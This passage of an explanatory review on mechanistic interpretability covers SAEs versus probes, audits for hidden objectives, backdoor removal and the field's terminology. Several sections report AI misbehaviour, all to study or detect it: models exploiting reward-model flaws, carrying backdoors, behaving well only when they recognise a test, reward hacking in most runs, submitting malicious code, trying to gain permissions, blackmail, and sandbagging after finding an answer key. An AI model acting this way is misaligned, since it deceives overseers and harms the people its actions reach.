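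For circuits, a method has to propose candidates of several sizes, and its score is the area under the curve of faithfulness (how closely a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour) against size. If two methods both find circuits that reproduce the behaviour with half of the model's components, but one also finds a circuit that does so with 1%, that method scores higher. The best results came from attribution methods, which use gradients to estimate how much each component matters, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to switch off.

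*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several methods and filtering out components whose influence varied too much both worked particularly well in a competition that used MIB. Arora and colleagues report that their method was the best attribution method on MIB.

These scores measure only whether a method has found the right parts. A method could top the MIB ranking for the two-name task without showing that one group of heads detects repeats and another copies names. According to *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026), finding circuits is increasingly automatic, but explaining what the parts do still largely requires people. The paper provides a benchmark for AI agents that attempt such explanations.

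### How much of a model's behaviour is covered?

Tracing a circuit for one chosen task doesn't show how much ordinary text people could explain in the same way. Shilov and colleagues, mostly at Goodfire, started with text rather than a chosen task. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million pieces of text, recorded the neurons that most influenced each next word, and grouped neurons that were often influential together into what they call communities. They then tested the communities on another 10 million texts.

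To pass, a community had to meet two main conditions on a given text. Removing it had to change the model's prediction substantially, by a KL divergence of at least 0.7. Keeping it while removing nearly all the other neurons in the same layers had to leave the prediction almost unchanged, with a divergence of at most 0.2. KL divergence is 0 if two sets of probabilities are identical, and a shift from 50–50 to 90–10 between two words would give about 0.5.

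They found thousands of communities. Here are some of them, with the model's top prediction before and after removal:

| Function | Neurons | End of the text | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose a word that can follow "an" | 6 | "Diagnostic services play an" | essential | crucial |
| Choose "is" or "are" after "there" | 9 | "put into five envelopes so that there" | are | is |
| Copy a name from earlier in the text | 7 | "should check the" | Delta | location |
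| Add | 8 | "43 active cases (40 at the border and" | three | four |

Removing all six neurons for "an" gave a median divergence of 4.99 on texts ending in "an". Keeping only those six and four others that are nearly always influential, and removing the rest of the 86,016 neurons in the same layers, gave 0.053. Removing any one of the six made almost no difference because the others compensated, so testing neurons one at a time would have missed this circuit. Such testing would have found the copying community, where removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

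In total, communities of up to 128 neurons passed on 10.3% of the texts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. A community passed if it accounted for what the neurons in at least one layer contributed at the last token, with attention and the other layers left unchanged, so a pass explains only part of a prediction. The share falls to 3.3% if a single community has to account for at least twelve of the model's 32 layers.

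Most of what the communities do is also simple. A language model sorted them by function and classified 42% as completing common phrases such as "each other". It classified only 3.7% as retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic. Those communities covered 2.9% of the texts that the sorted communities covered, or less than 0.2% of all the texts.

Shilov and colleagues say the true share of behaviour with a compact explanation could be higher than 10.3%. The method considers only the last token, so it misses computations that begin at earlier ones, and it can't put a neuron in two communities at the same level of detail. They also suggest that some computations may not depend on small groups of neurons, in which case a better search would not find them.

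## Does knowledge of internals help to audit, predict or correct a model?

Researchers can explain only a small part of how a language model produces text, but a partial explanation may still be useful. If it is right about something important, it should help people find a hidden flaw, predict a failure or repair one. Anyone can test this without settling the dispute over what a feature is, by checking whether a method based on the explanation beats the alternatives.

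Doing well on a practical task is imperfect evidence of understanding. A tool can work even if the explanation behind it is wrong. A probe meant to detect harmful intent might instead detect the odd phrasing of its training examples, and it would keep working until people changed how they wrote. A correct explanation can also be useless for the task. Someone who only gives network B positive numbers gains nothing from knowing that it fails on negative ones. Similarly, the work tracing where a model retrieves facts may well have been right, although its results barely helped anyone choose which layer to edit.

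### Sparse autoencoders against simpler tools

In 2024, both main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team concerned sparse autoencoders (SAEs). In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues from the team published a disappointing result from their attempt to detect harmful requests, including ones disguised with a jailbreak (a prompt written to get around a model's safety training). They trained their detectors on some jailbreaks and tested them on others. They had expected a probe limited to a few SAE latents to handle new jailbreaks better than an ordinary linear probe, because it would have fewer accidental patterns to rely on.

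The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A probe that used a single SAE latent could not fit even the training examples. With about 20 latents, a probe could fit them but did distinctly worse on new jailbreaks. Training the SAE further on chat data closed only about half of the gap.

One cause seems to be that the SAE loses information, since a linear probe also did worse when given the SAE's reconstruction instead of the original activations. Suppose a harmful request produces the activations (3, 1) and a harmless one produces (3, 0). An SAE that reconstructs both as (3, 0) makes a small error but deletes the only difference between them.

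The SAEs did help Smith and colleagues notice misleading patterns in their dataset, which they then cleaned up. The researchers suspect that simpler methods would have found the same patterns given more time.

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compared SAE probes with ordinary linear probes on many datasets under four difficult conditions: few examples, unbalanced classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. On average, the linear probes did better under all four. SAE probes sometimes won on individual datasets, but adding them to a pool of methods did not consistently raise the pool's score, as it should have if they captured something other probes miss. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the researchers acknowledge that some future form of SAE might do better.

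The benchmark *AxBench* (2025) covers steering as well as detection. To score a steering method, a language model gives each reply separate ratings from 0 to 2 for containing the intended concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes it 0. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering. For detection, the best method used the difference between the average activations with and without the concept. SAEs were not competitive at either task.

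*Steering LLMs?* (Jørgensen and Hansen, 2026) argues that this was partly unfair to SAEs. It used supervision to help select and label latents, and SAEs then performed nearly as well as LoRA, a form of extra training that takes little compute and that *AxBench* uses for comparison. Poor choices of latent therefore explain some of the earlier gap. But the main attraction of an SAE is that it needs no labelled examples, and someone who has them can usually learn a direction without an SAE. *Steering LLMs?* partly answers this objection, because the parts of its procedure based only on interpretability also picked latents whose effects matched their labels surprisingly well.

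These comparisons came late because researchers had mostly judged SAEs by how well they reconstruct activations. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* that this measure can be very misleading. They tested four SAE designs on synthetic data whose true features they knew. Three of the designs explained about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features.

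Researchers disagree about what the failures on practical tasks show. Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, told Google DeepMind's Neel Nanda that even a perfect SAE might not have performed best on the jailbreak test. He thought the test measured whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few sensible concepts, which need not be true however good the SAE is. He also pointed out that a linear probe is hardly an interpretability method if nobody examines what its direction means. When such a probe performs best, the task needed less interpretability of any kind than people thought.

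Nanda replied that he had changed his mind because SAEs had failed on several tasks and had many known flaws, not because of one experiment. He added that if SAEs were as good as people had hoped, good uses for them should be easier to find. Both can be right, since Marks was disputing only one piece of the evidence that Nanda was weighing.

Marks sees more promise in problems where the right data can't exist. Suppose every professor in a set of biographies is a man and every nurse is a woman. A classifier trained on them may rely on gender, and no example separates gender from profession. With an SAE, a person can find the latents for gender and switch them off without any new labels. Marks and others did this successfully, but deleting words such as "he" and "she" was later found to work well too. He concedes that this makes the success less impressive, though deleting words would not help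 with a less obvious concept.

When people know what they are looking for and can collect examples of it, the evidence clearly favours ordinary probes over SAEs. Frontier laboratories now use probes in safeguards against misuse, according to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026*. The case for SAEs is stronger when nobody knows what to look for.

### Searching for a hidden objective

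In 2025, Marks and co-authors set up a game to test whether teams could uncover a language model's hidden objective. They trained the model to do whatever it had learned that reward models rate highly. Reward models are automatic graders that score a model's answers during training. The training texts described supposed flaws in these graders, such as giving recipes higher scores when they include chocolate, and the model began to exploit flaws that it had never been rewarded for exploiting. Four teams who knew none of this then looked for anything worrying in the model and its cause.

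The three teams that had the model's weights and training data all found the objective. They used SAEs, tests of the model's behaviour and searches of the data. The fourth team could only converse with the model and did not find it.

The successful teams had two advantages whose effects the game can't separate, so the difference can't be credited to interpretability alone. The game is better evidence that access helps auditors than that any particular tool does. Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds text by its meaning, was a good way to investigate the training data, so an auditor who can search the data may not need an SAE.

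*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder version of this test, in which the auditors were AI agents without access to the training data. Agents with a natural-language autoencoder, which describes activations in words, uncovered a model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of runs, compared with less than 3% for agents that had only other interpretability tools. This is a large relative improvement, but the agents still failed in at least 85% of runs.

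Shone and Dunlap tried an approach that needs fewer resources: comparing each neuron of a finetuned model with the same neuron in the original. They used models that researchers had deliberately trained to have a hidden fault. Some had a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after narrow training, or had picked up a trait from data that seemed unrelated to it. The neurons that had changed helped an auditor find the trained behaviour from the weights. This works partly because finetuning reuses functions that the neurons already had, so labels for the original model's neurons remain informative.

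The comparison requires the original model, which an outside auditor may not have. A fault that developed gradually during a model's main training is also harder to find than one that someone recently trained into it, because there is no clean version to compare against.

Shone and Dunlap also tested the neurons as practical tools for steering models and detecting harmful text. A Claude agent or a simple search chose neurons for a concept based on the passages that activated them, their descriptions and the words that a Jacobian lens found in their output. This required no training or labeled examples. The neurons were better at steering than at detecting harmful text, and they steered the models about as well as trained methods. A developer who needs a quick way to control a model might start with them.

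### Repairing a fault

Researchers can also use an explanation to decide where to intervene. In 2025, Goel, Gurnee and others at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user would use the answer to cause harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%.

The researchers traced the mistakes to attention. Latents for harm on the answer options interacted with latents for refusal later in the prompt, which kept the relevant attention heads from attending to the correct option. The researchers identified a single refusal latent behind the effect, and steering against it brought accuracy back to 93% (120 of 129 questions).

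The explanation led the researchers to a very small change that reversed most of the effect, which is good evidence for it. The change may not be a repair anyone would want, since the model now helps people who have announced a harmful purpose. An open refusal would arguably be better than either answer. The researchers also chose the questions for their simplicity and used a small model from 2024.

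Detecting a fault doesn't guarantee being able to remove it. In *Ghost Hunt* (November 2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to 8 billion weights. They steered the models along a direction taken from a probe that uses six general questions, a recipe Anthropic had published for catching models with backdoors. This worked no better than steering in random directions, perhaps because later layers don't act on the probe's direction. A direction built from the backdoor's trigger worked better, but in practice a user wouldn't know the trigger. They also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

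Knowledge of internals is sometimes more useful for showing that a repair has failed. Shone and Dunlap examined published models whose developers had trained them to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. A normal test shows only that such a model now answers fewer questions correctly. Their analysis of the neurons suggests that most of the tested methods hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and that the methods that generalise best do so through something like a backdoor. If that is right, a low score is weak evidence that the model is safe, because someone might be able to recover the knowledge.

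### A model that passed its tests too easily

The clearest case of knowledge of internals changing the result of a real investigation is Anthropic's audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The rate of misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing alignment tests had unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognising tests and chose the most ethical action when it recognised one, so its good behaviour was weak evidence of what it would do elsewhere.

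Anthropic's interpretability researchers subtracted a direction for awareness of being tested from a model's activations. Misaligned behaviour then appeared in roughly 8% of cases, whereas an audit of the original outputs alone would have found none.

The direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. The method worked in practice even though the researchers had only a very incomplete idea of what was going on inside the model. However, pushing on a model's activations might itself cause bad behaviour, so the 8% could be partly a side effect of the intervention. Google DeepMind's team describes ruling out such side effects as a core difficulty for this kind of work. A useful control is to push equally hard in directions unrelated to testing.

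Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report cases where Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but did not write this down. They found these cases by generating verbal descriptions of the model's activations. Such descriptions can contain invented details, so the researchers checked their case studies with other interpretability methods and by varying the prompts.

Internals can also help with monitoring. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) studies agents that satisfy a task's scoring without doing what the user wanted, for instance by copying a remembered solution. Goodfire found that three of the most capable open models did this in 50–96% of runs, depending on the model and benchmark. Goodfire took a direction from simple made-up examples of code and built probes that caught cases missed by a language model reading the agents' written reasoning.

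Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so independent tests would be valuable. The direction could also produce false alarms. One of the ordinary texts that activated it most strongly was a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. A direction that responds to descriptions of cheating could also respond to an agent that considers cheating and decides against it.

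*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's investigations of serious incidents often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. One of these incidents occurred in July 2026, when Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. The institute replayed the scenario and found that telling the model its target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attacks. Replays like this show which facts in a prompt change the model's behaviour, but they are less useful for determining whether the model took the target to be real in the original run.

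Published safety assessments now draw some of their evidence from interpretability. In the two audits above, it supported the finding that a model was aware of being tested. It is much harder to use a lack of findings to argue that a model is safe. Suppose there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motivation, and that an auditor would find such a motivation 15% of the time if it existed and would never raise a false alarm. One clean audit lowers the probability of a hidden motivation to about 46%. Ten independent clean audits would lower it to about 16%, but audits with the same tool probably miss the same things, so they wouldn't be independent.

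### Why two leading teams changed their aims

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Google DeepMind's team was turning from complete reverse engineering to particular safety problems. One reason was that newer models show behaviour worth investigating, such as recognising when they are being tested, and researchers can also train a known fault into a model to study it. The team was also disappointed with the results of the more ambitious programme. SAEs still made substantial errors, with no sign that these would go away. When researchers removed a component, others compensated, which made the results hard to interpret. Most existing methods also worked poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools over many steps.

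The team now measures progress with what it calls proxy tasks, which are done on current models and stand in for problems people expect to have with future ones. One example is suppressing a model's awareness of being tested. Researchers try the simplest methods first and develop new ones only if those fail. The team still welcomes exploratory work but aims to limit it to about two weeks before looking for a task that can confirm the findings.

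The team admits that a proxy task can mislead too. A lie detector that recognises only explicit statements like "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a benchmark and still miss every strategic lie. Practical tests in general have this weakness, and the team responds by continuing to ask how the task might differ from the real goal.

Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change on 3 December 2026. Its main aim had been to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. According to Lindsey, it now gives more weight to work that could affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring models for misalignment they don't put into words, and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. The team still does basic science, though partly at levels of description other than neurons and circuits.

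Lindsey's reasons are mostly about growing demand. Models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what they write may catch less. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at solving problems this way than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Incidents also add to demand because people want to know what caused them.

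Google DeepMind's announcement is therefore partly a judgement on the ambitious programme by people who had spent years on it. Anthropic's doesn't imply that the programme failed, since a team might postpone it because other work had become urgent.

### The case for full reverse engineering

Some researchers think the pragmatic approach gives up too much. In the discussion that followed Google DeepMind's announcement, one commenter doubted that anyone can plan important discoveries by working backwards from their uses, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before they had them. Another replied that the vast majority of progress comes from small improvements. A third doubted that curiosity was a good guide, because it had also driven much of the AI progress that people now worry about.

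*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that the pragmatic programme compares interpretability methods, which are resource-intensive, with methods that never look inside the model. The work that survives this comparison, it argues, may not be the work that produces understanding. The objection has some merit for young methods, which often lose to mature ones at first. But if researchers didn't have to show a practical advantage, the field probably wouldn't have noticed that reconstruction scores were a poor guide.

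Other benefits would require a nearly complete account of a model's internals. Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has argued that developers can currently learn that a jailbreak exists only by finding one that works. He suggests that if they could look inside a model, they might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically and establish what dangerous knowledge the model has. A tool that finds some jailbreaks would be useful, but it couldn't show that none were left.

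Marks has long thought that if interpretability is ever going to be useful, vague and approximate interpretability should be useful already. That seems right for investigating a particular failure, as with Sonnet 4.5, but less so for supporting a claim about every possible input.

Work on the ambitious aim continues, including at Anthropic. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, want to read a network like a computer program, with one description that holds in every context. One obstacle is the useless connections that arise when features overlap. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, many connections join features that were never active together in millions of tokens. Turner and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer and scored each connection by how much it affects the output and whether the effect is helpful. If they could reliably identify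 the useless connections, they might be able to delete them, which would leave a much simpler network to read.

Cammarata is more optimistic about large models, since he expects AI agents to run experiments on neurons at a scale people could not manage. If he is right, full reverse engineering may have been slow mainly because it took so much human labour, and that constraint is easing. Google DeepMind's team doesn't rule this out. It regards ambitious reverse engineering as one bet among several, but wants to judge it, like everything else, by whether it helps with a task.

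## How do the field's words shape what people expect?

Researchers who disagree about the prospects for full reverse engineering often mean different things by "understand". Their choice of words also affects people who never read the experiments. Someone who hears that a language model has a "deception feature" will probably assume more than researchers have measured.

### Names that assume the result

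McDermott (1976), in *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, criticised other AI researchers for naming parts of their programs after abilities they hoped the parts would have. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed that it understands, which is what they need to show. McDermott advised giving the loop a meaningless name, such as G0034, and then trying to convince people that G0034 does some part of understanding.

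Envisioning's glossary entry *Wishful Mnemonics* gives GOAL, BELIEVE and KNOW as further examples and credits the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell with reviving the phrase in 2025 and 2026. Mitchell makes a related point about whole systems in Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), discussing why AI doesn't "think" or "reason" as people do.

*Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (Lipton and Steinhardt, 2018) uses the term "suggestive definition" for a technical term whose everyday meaning readers accept although nobody has argued for it. For example, "reading comprehension" had come to mean making accurate predictions on particular datasets. The paper cites a study of one such dataset, built from news passages, in which 73% of the questions could be answered from a single sentence and only 2% required several. A program could therefore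 score well on reading comprehension while rarely connecting one sentence with another.

A suggestive term is hard to get rid of once it has a technical meaning, because later papers have to adopt it or replace it, and either choice confuses readers. Lipton and Steinhardt also call "interpretability" a suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's term for a word that packs several meanings together. They think such words can be useful in ordinary speech or as the name of an aspiration, but not in a technical argument. They don't want to ban suggestive names, though, because a properly qualified comparison with human abilities can be a good source of ideas.

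### "Deception feature"

Some of the SAE latents that Templeton and colleagues found in Claude 3 Sonnet relate to deception. Researchers study such latents by measuring which texts activate them and how strengthening or suppressing them changes the model's output. This can show that a latent responds to text about deceit and affects what the model writes. But the phrase "deception feature" suggests that the model is deceiving someone whenever the latent is active. Templeton and colleagues warned against this reading, pointing out that knowing about lies, being able to lie and lying are different. For example, the latent could be active while the model honestly summarises a novel about a con artist.

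To justify the stronger reading, researchers would need cases in which a model gives an answer despite having the information to recognise that it is false. They could then compare the latent's activity in those cases with its activity in honest mistakes and in stories about liars. If the latent is equally active in all three, it detects a topic.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far*, a popular guide to interpretability, describes a case where a reasonable inference from labels was wrong. Anthropic's researchers investigated occasions when Claude Mythos Preview tried to hack the computer it was running on to get more permissions, and they found active latents for security risks and unsafe code. Suppressing these latents made the model more aggressive, though one might have expected from their labels that it would make the model safer. The latents had probably contributed to conclusions such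 as "this is a security risk, so I shouldn't do it". The labels may have described the subject matter correctly, but they didn't show how the model used it.

This case also supports using meaningful names. If the latent had been called G0034, nobody would have had any expectation about what suppressing it would do, so the result would have been less surprising and less informative. Other labels fit the results better. In an experiment designed to elicit blackmail from Claude, strengthening a direction labelled "desperation" made blackmail more likely, and strengthening one labelled "calm" made it less likely. This is evidence that the directions have some of the effects their names suggest, but not that the model feels anything.

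### "Thought"

Astral Codex Ten introduces mechanistic interpretability as the science of "reading an AI's mind". The Jacobian lens measures how much an activation tends to raise the probability of particular words. The resulting list of words leaves out how the concepts relate, so it usually has less structure than a person's thought.

Astral Codex Ten warns that a model used to describe activations in sentences tends to guess when it can't identify what is going on, so its descriptions may only seem to supply the missing structure.

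In one of the better examples, Mythos accidentally found an answer key during a test. According to the description of its activations, it planned to give the correct answer with low confidence because high confidence would look suspicious. It did so, which supports the description, but a good writer who knew only that Mythos had found the answers might have invented the same plan. A useful control would be to give the describing model the text of the episode without the activations and see whether it produces the same story.

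"Thought" is defensible as shorthand for content that affects a model's later output but that the model hasn't written down. The swaps of intermediate concepts, such as "spider" for "ant", are good evidence for such content. Many readers will also take the word to mean that the model has beliefs or an inner voice, which the swaps don't show.

### "Global workspace"

This name comes from a theory of the human brain that is meant to explain consciousness, so it connects what researchers found in Claude to consciousness. They measured a limited set of word-related directions that the model can report on and use for several purposes. Astral Codex Ten writes that the J-space seems to correspond to the model's "access consciousness", and immediately explains that this term covers only what a mind can report and doesn't imply experience. A reader could easily remember the phrase and forget the explanation,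 and some headlines about the J-space announced that Anthropic had found consciousness.

"Global workspace" is probably the most useful of the three names, because the theory behind it makes definite predictions. Anthropic's researchers tested some of them after Dehaene and Naccache raised questions, and the results partly fit the theory. "Thought" has no comparable theory, so it is harder to say what evidence would count against using it.

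The best way to judge a name may be to ask what its users would have to observe to give it up. By this standard, Tigges and colleagues chose their words well when they called neurons "sparse, concisely describable, and predictable", because they tested for each property and each test could have gone against them. It is much less clear what would show that a network is not "clean", the word in the title of Cammarata's essay.

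### "Most neurons" and "less than 0.01%"

Percentages can mislead in the same way as names. In October 2026, Cammarata wrote that people can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of top models' workings, according to *Media Monitor*. The first claim is about neurons and the second is about a model's workings, so the apparent gap between them doesn't mean that one is wrong by a factor of thousands.

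A small example shows how both could be right. Imagine two layers of 1,000 neurons each, in which every neuron in the first can influence every neuron in the second. Researchers have labelled 1,800 of the 2,000 neurons correctly:

labelled neurons = 1,800 / 2,000 = 90%

There are 1,000 × 1,000 possible influences between the layers, and researchers have traced and tested 100 of them:

explained influences = 100 / 1,000,000 = 0.01%

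Someone can truthfully say that researchers understand most of the neurons even when they understand almost none of the computation. This gap grows with the size of the network. A network with ten layers would have five times as many neurons to label as one with two layers, but 45 times as many possible influences between layers.

Requiring a correct label for every neuron behind a prediction is too strict for most purposes, since a prediction may be easy to explain even if a few minor contributors have no label. If each label independently had a 90% chance of being correct, a prediction that depends on 88 neurons would meet this standard less than 0.01% of the time. The largest Gemma 3 model needs about 286,000 neurons per token, according to inneratom-ai.

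These calculations show that the two statements are compatible, but they don't show how Hilton arrived at his figure. Even "0.01%" would be hard to defend as a share of weights. In Moonshot AI's open model, that share would be 280 million weights, more than a thousand times as many as the modular addition network has.

Hilton's figure makes more sense given what his organisation, the Alignment Research Center, wants from an explanation. In a post for the center, his colleague Michael Winer describes the hoped-for procedure. Researchers would detect structure as training adds it to a model, use that structure to estimate how often the model will fail catastrophically, and then train the model to lower the estimate. A list of neuron labels does not provide such an estimate. The largest network that the center's researchers think they more or less fully understand has 32 weights, so by their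 standard the share of a top model that is understood is close to zero.

Other researchers have measured something in between, and the results are easier to compare side by side:

| What the percentage counts | Model | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons in the last layer that are easy to interpret | InceptionV1, retrained with newer components | 99–100% |
| Neuron poles with one main job | Qwen3-32B | About 90% |
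| Texts on which a small group of neurons accounts for what at least one layer's neurons contribute to the next word | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3% |
| "Inner workings" that researchers understand | Top models | Less than 0.01% |

The third figure, from Shilov and colleagues, comes closest to measuring how much of the computation is explained, but it covers only part of each prediction. The percentages are not interchangeable, and each means little without the first column.

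### One result on two scales

The same measurement can seem large or small depending on the scale used to report it. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, complained that researchers usually report the damage done by an SAE as a change in loss, which makes it look small. He instead estimated how much computation it would take to train a model that performs as badly as one with an SAE inserted. With the best SAEs of the time, this was usually less than a tenth or a hundredth of the computation used to train the original model.

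The same conversion applies to the result of Tigges and colleagues, who set 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts to zero and saw the loss rise by 2.9%. Suppose the model's loss is 2.0, of which 1.7 is unavoidable because nobody can predict text perfectly, and that ten times as much training computation reduces the avoidable part by 29%. A 2.9% rise takes the loss from 2.0 to about 2.06, and the avoidable part from 0.30 to about 0.36. Under these assumptions, the damaged model performs like one trained with less than a third of the computation.

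The choice of curve makes a large difference, and the one above is invented. In reply to Bushnaq, Neel Nanda agreed with the general point but said the right curve is usually hard to find. He also guessed that SAEs could be useful despite the damage. A modest rise in loss is still an achievement when so many neurons are missing, but "only 2.9%" doesn't mean the model has kept 97% of its abilities.

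### Do transparent models help people notice mistakes?

Calling a model "transparent" suggests that people who can see how it works will notice when it goes wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh et al., 2021) tested this in experiments with 3,800 participants, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. The models all made the same predictions, but some used two inputs and others eight, and only some participants could see the formula.

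Participants who saw the formula with two inputs were better at predicting the model's output, which is what people usually mean when they call a simple model interpretable. But the researchers did not find that these participants followed the model's predictions more closely. Participants who could see a formula were also worse at noticing and correcting the model's large mistakes, such as a price much too high for an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The researchers suspected the extra information overloaded them.

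Specialists can also misunderstand interpretability tools. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and co-authors watched 11 data scientists use such tools and surveyed another 197. One kind of tool they tested produces a model with a separate curve for each input, like the pneumonia model described earlier, and the other divides a prediction among its inputs. The researchers had planted common faults in the data, such as missing ages replaced with the average age. The data scientists often trusted the tools too much and misused them, and few could accurately describe what the charts showed.

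Neither experiment involved circuits or SAEs, and a specialist auditing a language model has more time than someone pricing an apartment online. But the results show that following a model, trusting it and catching its mistakes are separate outcomes, so a study that measures one isn't evidence of the others. They also suggest a risk for tools that label neurons in plain English. Users may notice when a chart confuses them but feel no need to ask what a familiar word like "deception" means.

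### Promises and headlines

In a 2025 essay, Amodei said Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. He also bet that within five to ten years it would dependably diagnose even very advanced models, like a brain scan for AI. He acknowledged that much was still missing, and wrote that outsiders are right to be concerned when they learn that developers don't understand their own creations.

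"Most" is as hard to define here as it is for neurons, because nobody has a list of all the problems in a model. Researchers can count only the faults they have planted or already know about. On one such test, described earlier, AI agents that had a natural-language autoencoder uncovered a model's hidden motivation in 12–15% of runs. That is well short of reliable, although human teams with access to the training data did much better on a related test. Unless Anthropic says in advance which problems count, people could disagree at the end of 2027 about whether the same results meet the goal.

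AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* makes a more pessimistic forecast. It argues that a modern model takes up terabytes, so it seems unlikely that anyone could compress its behaviour into a paragraph, which takes up less than a kilobyte. Because the model is more than a billion times larger, this is a strong argument against explaining everything it does in a form that a person can keep in mind, but a weak one against explaining a single failure in a paragraph. The argument also assumes that a person has to take in the whole explanation, whereas Cammarata expects AI agents to run many of the experiments.

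In 2023, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz overstated the field's progress to policymakers, telling them that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box problem. Nanda responded that almost any machine learning researcher should have known this was false, as quoted in *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, a page on If Anyone Builds It, the website for a book about the dangers of superintelligent AI. The page also quotes Leo Gao of OpenAI, who said in 2024 that it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work".

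Coverage of the October 2026 essay was mixed. DeepTech深科技's *AI黑箱要被AI破解了？* (2026) asked whether AI was about to crack its own black box, and its headline said the functions of 90% of neurons can be explained. Leiphone's headline said that AI is not a black box and that 99% of neurons are clearly visible. In the essay, about 90% of the poles in a language model have one main job, and only about 2–4% are not yet understood. By that count, the first headline's figure was cautious and the second's was slightly too high for the language model, though 99% matches the figure for the last layer of a much smaller image model.

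A more serious problem is that neither headline distinguishes neurons from the computation they carry out together. IBTimes UK's headline called Cammarata the researcher who "helped prove" that AI was a tangled black box, but he had helped to establish a hypothesis supported by a few examples. According to *Media Monitor*, one researcher called the essay a major moment in scientific history and another called it the most important AI paper of the year. Cammarata had called it only a working hypothesis.

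### What European law asks for

Laws also use the field's words, often without defining them. Nautilus' *Is Artificial Intelligence Permanently Inscrutable?* criticized an earlier European proposal for a "right to explanation" because its drafters had not specified what "transparency" meant.

Two articles of the EU's AI Act concern what people should be able to learn about a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan. Article 13 requires developers to make such a system transparent enough that the organisations using it can interpret its output and use it appropriately. Article 86 applies when the system contributes to a decision that seriously affects someone. If that person believes the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main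 elements of the decision.

The obligations for high-risk systems, including Article 13, do not apply yet. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that are already regulated. It is less clear whether the postponement affects Article 86, which is in a separate part of the Act, on remedies, but depends on which systems count as high-risk.

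Suppose an employer uses a language model to score applications, and a rejected applicant asks for an explanation. The employer can describe the model's role without knowing anything about its internals, for instance by saying that the model ranked the applicant 40th and that a recruiter read only the top 20 applications. The main elements of the decision are harder, and the methods described so far differ in how much they could help:

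- **The weights.** They determine the score exactly but would mean nothing to the applicant. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a similar phrase in data protection law, in a case about an automated credit check. It held that handing over a complex formula is not enough.
- **The model's own reasons.** These would be clear, but they could be false, like Claude's account of how it adds.
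- **An attribution graph.** It might show which parts of the application mattered. But specialists have to interpret each graph, and Anthropic's researchers found them satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.
- **The Jacobian lens.** It could alert the employer if "pregnancy" came up while the model was reading about a gap in someone's career. If the word didn't come up, that wouldn't rule out discrimination.
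- **Tests on altered applications.** The employer could add two years of experience and see whether the score changes. The court suggested that information of this kind might be enough in the credit case. It requires no access to the model's internals.
- **A readable model.** A short list of rules, of the kind Rudin recommends, would give the applicant the actual reason for the score.

The readable model fits the wording of both articles best. For a language model, the most practical choice is probably to test it on altered applications and use evidence from its internals as a check when something looks wrong. No method described so far could guarantee for every applicant that the stated reasons are the ones the model used. Neither article explicitly requires reverse engineering, so an employer might meet both obligations with a model whose mechanism nobody can explain.
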